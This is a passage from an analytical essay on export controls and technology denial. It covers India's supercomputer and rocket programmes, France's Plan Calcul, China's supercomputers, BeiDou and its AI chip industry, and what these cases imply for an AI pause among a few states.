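In an essay for the Takshashila Institution, Goswami takes a more positive view and credits missile technology controls with pushing India to develop cheap satellite launches. But the PSLV, the rocket that established India's reputation in that business, uses engine technology that Indian engineers learned in France, where about 35 of them put in 100 person-years of work. The PSLV had flown 25 successful missions in a row when SP's Aviation compared it with the cryogenic rocket, whose record the magazine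 called "somewhat uninspiring".

### PARAM

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, and asked for a two-processor Cray XMP-24. After long arguments about safeguards, the United States agreed in October 1987 to sell only the one-processor XMP-14 (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). An Indian minister assured parliament that the smaller model contained "exactly the same technology" (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987).

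In August 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with about $12 million for three years. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* gives the delays over the Cray as the main motive, along with a belief that Indian engineers could build a supercomputer.

Cray's supercomputers used a few extremely fast processors. C-DAC instead joined many slower ones and divided each calculation among them. It used transputers, chips that the British company Inmos had designed for this purpose. Geospatial World notes that the American embargo didn't cover them. C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype in 1990 and delivered the full 256-processor machine in August 1991. Patnaik writes that "only the chips were imported", but the chips were the hardest part to make.

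The PARAM 8000 could in theory perform a billion calculations a second. In real use it performed between 100 and 200 million, because its processors spent much of their time exchanging data or waiting for each other. A one-processor Cray XMP had a theoretical maximum of a little over 200 million and usually ran closer to its maximum than the PARAM did. About four years after the refusal, India could therefore roughly match this smaller Cray on suitable problems, but the best American machines of 1991 were many times faster.

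A second Cray sale, to the Indian Institute of Science, collapsed in December 1992 after another two years of dispute over safeguards, leaving the finished $10 million machine on the factory floor. In *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, Auerbach (1993) reported that PARAM by then had 14 buyers, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, at about $350,000 each. A Cray official complained that the US government had "essentially created competition". Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for strict controls, thought India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. He argued that a buyer's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell them an assault rifle.

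Milhollin was right that PARAM was weaker than Cray's best models, but India could use it however it liked. Staff enforcing the American conditions on the Cray that India did buy had turned away engineers working on combat aircraft and missiles. By refusing the second sale, the United States gave up that kind of control over a machine of similar power.

The competition was short-lived. By October 1996 Washington had relaxed its rules and Cray was selling more advanced models in India (Martin and Raghuram, 1996, *Fray over Cray*). India's weather agencies later signed a $67 million contract with Cray, and the two machines they deployed became the country's largest supercomputing resource (R&D World, *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers*). Goswami puts the domestic content of India's recent supercomputers at about 50%. He also dates the American restrictions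 to India's 1998 nuclear tests, seven years after PARAM began running.

### Why the engine took so much longer

C-DAC's engineers could buy their most difficult component from a catalogue. Patnaik still puts the work on the first two PARAM models at more than 300 person-years, but much of it was software, and a programmer whose code crashes can correct it and try again the same day.

After Russia withdrew its help, ISRO could not buy the technology it needed off the shelf. A cryogenic engine has pumps that spin at very high speed in liquid hydrogen at −253°C, close to a chamber where gas burns at around 3,000°C. The metals, seals and welds must survive these conditions, and the engine must ignite in a near-vacuum after the lower stages have burned out. Engineers can test much of this on the ground, but the final test is a flight, which uses up a rocket. After the failed ignition in 2010,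 ISRO took almost four years to fly another domestic engine successfully.

Finished engines, and possibly the drawings, did not supply all the missing know-how. A drawing gives the dimensions of a weld, but it doesn't explain how to make the weld or how the engineers who specified it knew it would hold. Russian specialists could have explained both, and preventing that was the part of the deal Washington cared about most.

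### Plan Calcul

In the 1960s the United States used computer exports to put pressure on the French nuclear programme. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) made it US policy to oppose new nuclear forces outside NATO's control. Later that year officials had to decide whether this policy covered two computer sales to France. Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the answer depended largely on whether blocking the sales would slow French weapons work enough to justify interfering with trade.

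In May 1965, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), the United States refused to license the sale of a new American supercomputer to France's atomic energy commission. Some accounts date the refusal to 1966. France already had several computer makers, but the largest, Bull, had come under the control of General Electric in 1964. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded to the refusal and the takeover with Plan Calcul, a programme to build up a French computer industry. At the end of 1966 it created the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII) out of smaller firms.

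CII concentrated on mid-sized business computers, where the sales were, rather than on the supercomputers the United States had refused to supply. Its plans for a very large machine stayed vague, and it never produced a supercomputer. Its first big model was an American design made under licence, and computers of its own design followed around 1970.

French scientists soon had less need for a French-built supercomputer. In October 1966, before CII had started work, the French and American finance ministers agreed that the French atomic energy commission could buy American supercomputers for civilian research, but not for weapons. A Control Data 6600 arrived a year later and a large IBM computer in 1968. By 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. The ban on weapons use remained, but France still tested a hydrogen bomb in August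 1968.

A decade after the refusal, French weapons designers had ordered a newer Control Data computer, but the ban still applied, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt explained to Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Some officials wanted to grant the licence in return for French restraint on nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer gave the United States enough leverage.

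CII also had little protection in its chosen market, business computers. The embargo covered only the most powerful machines and only some buyers, so IBM kept selling business computers to French companies. CII depended instead on the state. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that the government had hoped to set up a normal commercial industry but became its funder, entrepreneur and customer. A joint venture with Siemens and Philips ended in 1975, when France chose to merge CII with Honeywell Bull, a subsidiary of an American company. Time wrote that the plan had lasted "nearly nine years".

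### China's supercomputers

In June 2013 Tianhe-2, built by China's National University of Defense Technology, became the world's fastest computer. It ran on Intel processors, and the university planned to roughly double its power with newer ones. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence to supply them, then refused to grant one. In February 2015 the department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on the Entity List, citing suspected work on nuclear explosives.

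Sixteen months later a different Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place using domestic processors. It scored 93 petaflops (93 million billion calculations a second), nearly three times as much as Tianhe-2. The dates don't support the claim that denial backfires, although people who make that claim often cite TaihuLight. Its processor belonged to a series that went back to 2006, and an earlier model had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011. The new version had 260 cores, and the machine needed about 41,000 of these processors. Designing such a chip, manufacturing it in those numbers and getting the system to work would normally take several years.

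The university that was refused Intel chips is a better test. In July 2015 the university presented a domestic replacement, later named Matrix-2000, too soon after the refusal for engineers to have designed it from scratch. The upgraded supercomputer, Tianhe-2A, was ready around the end of 2017, about two years behind the original plan, and reached 61 petaflops. Alongside the new Chinese chips, it still used the Intel main processors that the university had bought before the refusal.

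TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world on the standard ranking, which measures arithmetic speed, until the American Summit overtook it in June 2018. On a second test, which depends more on moving data in and out of memory, TaihuLight was slower than both Tianhe-2 and a Japanese computer from 2011. It also used network chips from the Israeli company Mellanox, and its builders did not disclose which factory had made the processors, so its performance does not prove that China could build such a machine without foreign suppliers.

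### BeiDou

A navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive from satellites. The United States let anyone use the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but until May 2000 it deliberately made that signal less accurate than the military one. It could also deny the signal to an enemy in wartime. It never formally refused China access, so BeiDou, the Chinese alternative, was a response to the possibility of denial. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that countries will build alternatives like this before they are denied access.

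Chinese engineers proposed a satellite positioning system in 1983 and tried out the idea in 1989, and the government approved BeiDou in 1994. Chinese accounts often trace the project instead to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1996, when, according to a retired officer, the military lost track of test missiles because GPS failed.

The first two BeiDou satellites went up in late 2000, only six years after approval, thanks to a simpler design. GPS satellites carry atomic clocks, but the early BeiDou satellites only relayed signals between the user and a ground station, which did the timing and calculated the position. Two satellites and a map of ground elevations were enough for a basic service. But the system covered only China and its surroundings, could handle a limited number of users, and required each user to transmit a signal that an enemy might detect.

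China needed precise clocks in orbit to offer a service like GPS, because a timing error of a millionth of a second puts a position out by about 300 metres. It joined Europe's Galileo navigation project in 2003 and bought Swiss atomic clocks for some of its second-generation satellites while its own engineers learned to make them. Service began across the Asia-Pacific region in December 2012 and worldwide in July 2020, with Chinese clocks on the newest satellites. Global service came 26 years after the programme's approval and 25 years after the United States declared GPS fully operational. China spent most of that time catching up with a service whose basic purpose had hardly changed.

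### Buying parts and learning a craft

The quickest products came from engineers who could assemble parts already on sale, as with PARAM, or who had started years before the refusal, as with TaihuLight. BeiDou's designers made quick progress while they could avoid putting clocks in orbit. Once they needed the clocks, they had to learn a craft through years of trial and error, as ISRO's engine builders did.

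Short development times can therefore be a sign of continuing dependence. India had a supercomputer within four years because a British company would sell it processors. If Britain had joined the embargo, C-DAC would have needed another supplier or its own chips, which it couldn't have learned to make in three years on $12 million. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study of American policy in the 1990s, concluded that exports of certain computer systems could not be effectively controlled. One reason may be that a buyer can combine many ordinary components into a machine that suppliers would refuse to sell whole, as India did with PARAM, provided the components remain on sale.

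The French case shows how an excluded state with money, engineers and political will can still end up without its own version of the denied product. Once the United States let most French scientists buy what they wanted, a domestic supercomputer had few potential customers. Partial denial had a similar effect in India after Cray returned in 1996.

PARAM is the only one of the five programmes for which the refusal looks like a main reason for starting. ISRO had worked on cryogenic engines long before it lost Russian help, BeiDou began without a refusal, and China already had a line of supercomputer processors. Plan Calcul was a response to the takeover of Bull as well as to the embargo. These five well-known cases were selected for their success, which limits what they can prove. They suggest, though, that refusing to teach a country how to build a machine delays it longer than refusing to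 supply a finished one, provided that no one else is willing to teach it.

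## China's chip industry since 2019

The United States has tried to leave China no alternative supplier like the one India found in Britain. It first restricted the factories that made chips for Chinese designers, then sales of chips and the machines that make them, and finally access to rented computing power. At times it also eased some restrictions.

- May 2019: The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List.
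- July 2019: Under American pressure, the Dutch government cancelled a licence to export EUV machines to SMIC, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.
- 2020: The Commerce Department extended its Huawei controls to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, which cost Huawei its supplier TSMC. In December it put SMIC on the Entity List, to keep it from buying tools for chips of 10 nanometres and below.
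- October 2022: The department restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole of China. In December it also listed the memory maker YMTC, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities*.
- October 2023: The department changed the performance limits for controlled chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. It also began to require licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, a requirement that officials reaffirmed in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.
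- December 2024: The department restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).
- May 2025: The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports to the whole world.
- November 2025: BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put on hold a rule that extended the Entity List to listed firms' affiliates. BIS is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.
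- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some chips going to China.
- November 2026: A new rule restricted the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad.

BIS (2026) presented the latest rule as a way to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips that they are not allowed to buy. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is only about 760 Nvidia H100s, the 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also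 adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and tightens Chinese designers' access to foreign foundries.

Denial therefore began at different times for different parts of the industry. Huawei has had since 2020 to replace TSMC, but Chinese designers could still legally buy Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until the end of 2024.

### AI chip design

Huawei was already designing AI chips when the United States added it to the Entity List in May 2019. It had announced its Ascend series in October 2018, and TSMC manufactured the first models.

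The research organisation Epoch AI compared Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, with Nvidia's chips. On 8-bit numbers, a format common in AI, the 950 does about half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's more recent B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 on 4-bit numbers. Epoch assumes that the better version of the 950 sells for about $20,000 and a B300 for $40,000, which narrows the gap to 3.4 times per dollar. The two chips may be able to move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar, which matters more than calculation speed for some kinds of work.

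Huawei is improving quickly. In September 2026 it said that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*, in the state-run Global Times). But Nvidia is improving too, and Epoch expects the gap per chip to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip likely to come close to Nvidia's B200, which dates from late 2024, is due in late 2028. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) concludes that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind until 2030.

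Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia joins 72 chips in a rack, while Huawei planned to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, whereas data between distant chips in Huawei's largest system has to cross several layers of shared switches. Performance therefore depends on whether software can keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

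Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training on Ascend is possible, and Huawei has trained its own large models, called Pangu, on these chips. But Ascend chips have relied on foreign parts. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, they found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese labs use more domestic chips than they did, but Epoch finds that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

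### Fabrication

After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the company had no factory for its best designs until SMIC learned to make them. In August 2023, about three years after the cutoff, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. TSMC had reached 7 nanometres in 2018.

SMIC's best process in mass production now fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. A teardown of a Huawei phone chip made with the SMIC process found that it was denser than its predecessors but still well behind foreign chips in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print its finest patterns in several exposures. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20% denser, and doesn't expect the company to get past the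 equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

Outsiders can only guess at SMIC's yields. Epoch illustrates the problem by assuming that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, and that defects are equally common on larger chips. If defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

A yield of 70% on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that defect density, the formula gives the yields below. A die is a single piece of silicon, and each of these Ascend chips has two.

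| Die | Area (mm²) | Implied yield |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

On these assumptions, one wafer would provide enough good dies for about 25 Ascend 950s but only seven 910Cs. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it began to rely more on SMIC. Smaller dies are easier to produce, but they leave each chip with less silicon for computation.

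SMIC used 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7% in the second. Its revenue was $3.19 billion, a third higher than a year earlier. It could process the equivalent of 1.12 million 20-centimetre wafers a month, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

These totals are a poor guide to AI chip production. A million Ascend 950s would need about 40,000 large wafers a year at the yields above, less than 1% of what SMIC can process. Ma (2026) reported in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the unexpectedly strong quarter to chips that manage power, store data or control other components in AI systems. Most of these chips don't need a 7-nanometre process. The lines that can make AI processors are a small part of SMIC and also have to make Huawei's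 phone chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, regard these lines as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

### Memory

Epoch considers HBM an even tighter limit than processors, at least for Huawei. It estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has access to about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei. The leading Chinese maker, CXMT, has only recently begun mass-producing HBM. It devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and analysts expected 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If CXMT meets that schedule, Nvidia's 73-fold advantage would shrink to about 11-fold in 2028.

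Chinese firms put off the problem by stockpiling roughly 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls of December 2024 took effect. Much of this went into the Ascend chips of 2025, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Smuggled memory adds to the supply, but nobody knows by how much. Epoch's estimate relies on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two distributors of Samsung products.

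Huawei has also designed a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. It uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large volumes. It has as much memory as the 910C but can access it only half as fast. Huawei intends it mainly for the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the prompt. That stage takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data, so slow memory matters less. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same processor and handles the work that needs faster memory.

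### Lithography and a way round it

China is furthest from independence in chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2023, according to CSIS, or about 15%, according to the equity research firm Bernstein. Nearly all of it was for older kinds of chips. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, before 2025 and domestic EUV machines before 2030. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese industry to produce the advanced lithography machines it lacks until after 2030.

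Fabs in China run largely on foreign machines. Since October 2022 a US rule has barred American engineers from supporting the most advanced fabs, but in late 2024 they could still legally service fabs that make older chips. Before the rule, foreign toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan and install production lines, and sometimes did contract research on advanced processes for them.

Huawei hopes to work around its limits in lithography by stacking. Its technique, called LogicFolding, splits a processor between two bonded layers of silicon, so that more transistors fit above the same area. Huawei reports that this raised the density of its 2026 phone chip by 54% and that the chip used 41% less power. A large AI chip is much harder to stack because it gives off far more heat and is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei doesn't plan to stack its Ascend AI chips until 2030. Nvidia expects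 to stack its own chips in 2028, using a far denser process.

American controls don't cover most bonding tools, which may be one reason Huawei chose this method. Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for one important type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last quarter. Huawei may thus come to rely more on Besi's machines as it relies less on lithography from ASML, which is also Dutch. Chinese firms are developing their own bonding machines, and the toolmaker Naura presented one in March 2026.

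### How much China makes

Huawei now sells a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but those chips provide much less than a quarter of the compute. Epoch compares the two companies' compute by converting each one's output into the number of H100s with the same theoretical performance.

| Output | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chips, 2025 | 0.8 million | 4.5 million | 18% |
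| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Compute in H100s, 2026 | 0.88 million | 23 million | 4% |
| Compute in H100s, 2028, using only Chinese HBM | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | 1% |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached similar figures using assumptions it called very aggressive. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce 4% of Nvidia's compute in the first year and 2% in the second. Both estimates leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80%, so the national total for 2026 would be around 1.1 million H100s. The estimates also leave out the AI chips that Google and other American companies design for themselves, and counting those would widen the gap.

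About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign memory. Epoch's central estimate is 750,000 Ascend 950PRs without HBM, 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, of which 240,000 have Chinese HBM and 80,000 have smuggled HBM. The chips with Chinese memory are equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, or just over 2% of Nvidia's output. That is the nearest available figure for what Huawei can make without foreign components, although production still depends on the foreign machines in SMIC's fabs. The 2028 forecast of 1% is lower partly because it excludes chips without HBM, which Huawei could keep making if it had to.

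The outlook for 2030 is better. Epoch's optimistic case assumes that China increases the number of wafers it uses for HBM 18-fold after 2026. Huawei would then produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. This would be at most 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028, but between half and three quarters of what Nvidia made in 2026. China could then build data centres on the scale of those that American companies were filling in 2026.

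### A shortage of compute

Chinese developers want far more compute than Chinese factories can provide. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). An analyst said that DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). SMIC's managers expect wafers to remain scarce in 2027, according to a broker's note (付 and 王 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*).

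Many firms have made up the difference by renting compute abroad. Kok and colleagues quote an estimate from the research firm Hutong that foreign data centres supplied roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies before the November rule. The Institute for Progress had projected that this rented compute would grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the 30% share and the one million figure are both right, Chinese firms had a total of about 3.3 million H100 equivalents, nearly four times what Huawei makes in a year.

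The new rule had an immediate effect. Tencent's president said its next generation of AI models could take longer, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

Smuggling is a second source of compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 and its share of the server and cooling, this would be about a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026. Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. The value of server imports from Taiwan that China records is 75 times the value of server exports to China that Taiwan records, because Taiwan counts the first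 country a server goes to and China counts the country that made it. Some of these are ordinary servers that anyone may export, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is consistent with the price of AI servers.

### Evidence that controls built up the industry

Chinese chipmakers now have customers they would once have had to win from foreign rivals. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes American sanctions as giving SMIC a captive AI market in which it could raise prices. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but by June 2026 Huawei and Cambricon were on course to dominate the market for AI servers, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* counts this protected home market among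 China's structural advantages. The blockade gave French cotton spinners a similar protected market.

The Chinese government also increased its support. In April 2018 the United States cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American-designed chips, and CSIS finds that this made a deep impression on Chinese leaders. Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" for the chip industry. The national chip fund raised new money in 2019 and 2024, each time more than before.

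Buyers who had preferred foreign suppliers began to try Chinese ones. In 2019 YMTC started a campaign to remove American technology from its production. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time, and YMTC formed partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. Significant American controls did not apply to YMTC until 2022, so the company was preparing for a cut-off in advance, as governments do in Clayton and colleagues' model.

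Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that export controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying this, but its switch to SMIC is hard to explain otherwise, because TSMC made better chips and Huawei used them for as long as it could. Even after the controls cut off its access to TSMC, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024.

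High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the clearest case of denial leading to new production. Chinese chip designers bought millions of units of Korean HBM until the export controls took effect, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT was due to expand its HBM capacity sixfold in 2026. CXMT might have entered this market anyway, as memory makers elsewhere did when AI drove up demand, but probably more slowly if Samsung had still been selling to Chinese designers.

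### Evidence that the growth had other causes

Much of the policy predates the controls. China published a national chip plan in 2014 and set up a fund that began with $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. A September 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing imports at each stage of production. For example, Chinese suppliers were to provide half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. A 2006 science plan had already called for self-sufficiency in chips, though with less money behind it.

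China also did not advance fastest where the controls were strictest. In September 2024, Bernstein expected it to beat its 2015 targets for chip design and manufacturing but perhaps miss those for equipment and materials. CSIS concludes that progress depended mainly on how complex each technology and its market were, and that China progressed most in industries with no export controls, such as solar cells and electric cars. Foreign companies often helped. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and its suppliers also sell to its Chinese competitors.

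This comparison shows that China can build a leading industry without being denied technology. It is weaker evidence that denial doesn't help, because the United States chose to control the technologies that were hardest to copy. We would expect China to progress more slowly in lithography than in solar panels even without controls.

Research budgets at the eight largest listed Chinese chip toolmakers grew very quickly from 2015, before the controls, and somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 made Chinese customers keener to buy local machines while Chinese toolmakers could still get American parts and advice. The rules of 2022 and 2023 cut off that help. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that Chinese fabs were buying so many foreign machines before new controls that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. The figures exclude Huawei's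 own equipment subsidiaries, which don't publish their budgets.

Chinese toolmakers received little protection from foreign competition, as those purchases show. The three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. By mid-2024 Chinese fabs had bought more machines than they could install, according to the heads of two Dutch equipment companies. Chinese toolmakers thus lost some of their own suppliers while their foreign rivals kept selling in China, which is close to the worst combination for an infant industry.

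The controls also did direct damage. CSIS finds that they reversed Chinese progress in flash memory, YMTC's business, and in smartphone chip design, though perhaps only temporarily.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese AI chip designers get some of their protection from their own government. In September 2025 China's internet regulator ordered leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and to cancel existing orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. The United States later granted some licences for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 of the chips to enter from Hong Kong, Reuters reported in November 2026. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China.

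An H200 does as many calculations a second as an H100, so Beijing was holding up computing power equal to two thirds of Huawei's output for the year, during a shortage. A government willing to do this can protect its chip designers without American export controls. Holding up chip imports works like a tariff and doesn't cut fabs off from foreign machines.

It is harder to say whether Beijing would have gone so far if the United States had never cut off anyone's supply. Its 2015 targets show that it wanted domestic chips, but for years it let Chinese companies buy as many from Nvidia as they liked. It stopped doing so after seven years in which Washington had shown that it could withdraw supplies at short notice. American denial therefore probably strengthened an existing policy, which Beijing now has its own reasons to continue whatever Washington does.

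The effect also seems to differ between chip design and fabrication. Huawei could already design chips, and the controls brought it customers. They also gave SMIC, which fabricates chips, an important customer, but deprived it of the machines it needed to serve that customer well. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still be buying better chips from TSMC, and Chinese AI developers would have much more compute, most of it from Nvidia. The controls have probably increased the share of its AI chips that China makes itself while reducing its total compute. This agrees with the studies of individual firms, in which importers did more research but still went without many of the controlled goods.

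### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group modelled how American policy and Chinese chip production might determine the balance of compute by 2030. It divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Both quantities are accumulated stocks, so the ratio can't be compared directly with Epoch's figures for annual output.

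| American policy | 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Commercial | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Under the commercial policy, Chinese firms may rent compute from American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States restricts renting, suppresses smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 exports, which doubles the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12. Restricting renting could account for only part of that increase. If rented compute is 30% of the Chinese total, losing all of it would raise the ratio from 6 to about 8.6. The rest would have to come from less smuggling, fewer licensed chips and faster growth in American compute. Both policies depend on officials being able to close loopholes in the export controls, which they have not managed so far.

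In the first years, the outcome depends mostly on enforcement, because Chinese factories can't expand quickly enough to replace what developers lose. By 2030, it depends mostly on how much those factories have grown. Under strict enforcement, strong growth in domestic production gives Chinese firms more than three times as much compute, relative to the United States, as weak growth does. Domestic production matters less under the commercial policy because Chinese firms have other sources.

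Rhodium does not assume that strict controls speed up Chinese production. The American lead would shrink to fivefold, the same as under the commercial policy, only if strict controls alone turned weak Chinese growth into strong growth. If they had any smaller effect, the lead would be larger under strict enforcement than under the commercial policy.

The fivefold lead would be more secure under the commercial policy with weak growth, because Chinese firms would rent much of their compute from American companies and Washington could cut them off. Under strict enforcement with strong growth, most of their compute would come from Chinese factories, which would go on producing after 2030. If strict enforcement backfired, the United States would therefore lose leverage before it lost any of its lead.

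Epoch's forecasts suggest strong growth is the less likely outcome. Even in Epoch's optimistic case, Huawei's output in 2030 is about a seventh of Nvidia's in 2028. The main uncertainties are whether CXMT can raise its HBM yields, whether SMIC can expand its 7-nanometre lines with the foreign machines it already has, and whether stacking works for large chips.

Rhodium thinks neither policy is likely in its pure form. It expects the United States to waver between them, partly for fear of Chinese retaliation, while China keeps pursuing self-reliance. China would then have a motive to replace American compute while still having access to some of it.

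## What the record implies for an AI pause among a few states

An AI pause lasts for a limited time, so it matters a great deal how long excluded states have taken to build what suppliers refused them. The table lists these times in years, starting from each refusal.

| Case | Year of denial | Prior help or experience | Time to first product | Time to parity | Supply independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
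| Britain, atomic bomb | 1946 | Wartime work at Los Alamos | 6 years | Fixed standard | No; American missiles |
| France, atomic bomb | 1946 | Reactor work in Canada | 13.5 years | Fixed standard | After at least 28 years |
| Soviet Union, computers | 1949 | Own research | 2 years | Not in 42 years | No; Western chipmaking tools |
| China, atomic bomb | 1959 | Soviet plants, designs and training | 5 years | Fixed standard | Yes, for warheads |
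| France, supercomputer | 1965 | Several computer makers | None | Not reached | No |
| India, power reactors | 1974 | Canadian design | 9 years | 31 years to match Canada's 1971 size | Yes, except uranium |
| India, supercomputer | 1987 | Skilled engineers | 4 years | Not reached | No; British processors |
| India, cryogenic engine | 1993 | Own designs, finished Russian engines | 20.5 years | 20.5 years, in efficiency | Largely |
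| China, satellite navigation | No refusal; approved 1994 | Satellites and rockets | 6 years | 26 years | Largely |
| China, supercomputer | 2015 | Own processors since 2006 | 1 year | 1 year, in speed | Unproven |
| China, 7-nanometre chips | 2020 | TSMC's manufacturing, foreign machines | 3 years | Not by 2026 | No |
| Russia, processors | 2022 | TSMC's manufacturing | None by 2026 | Not reached | No |

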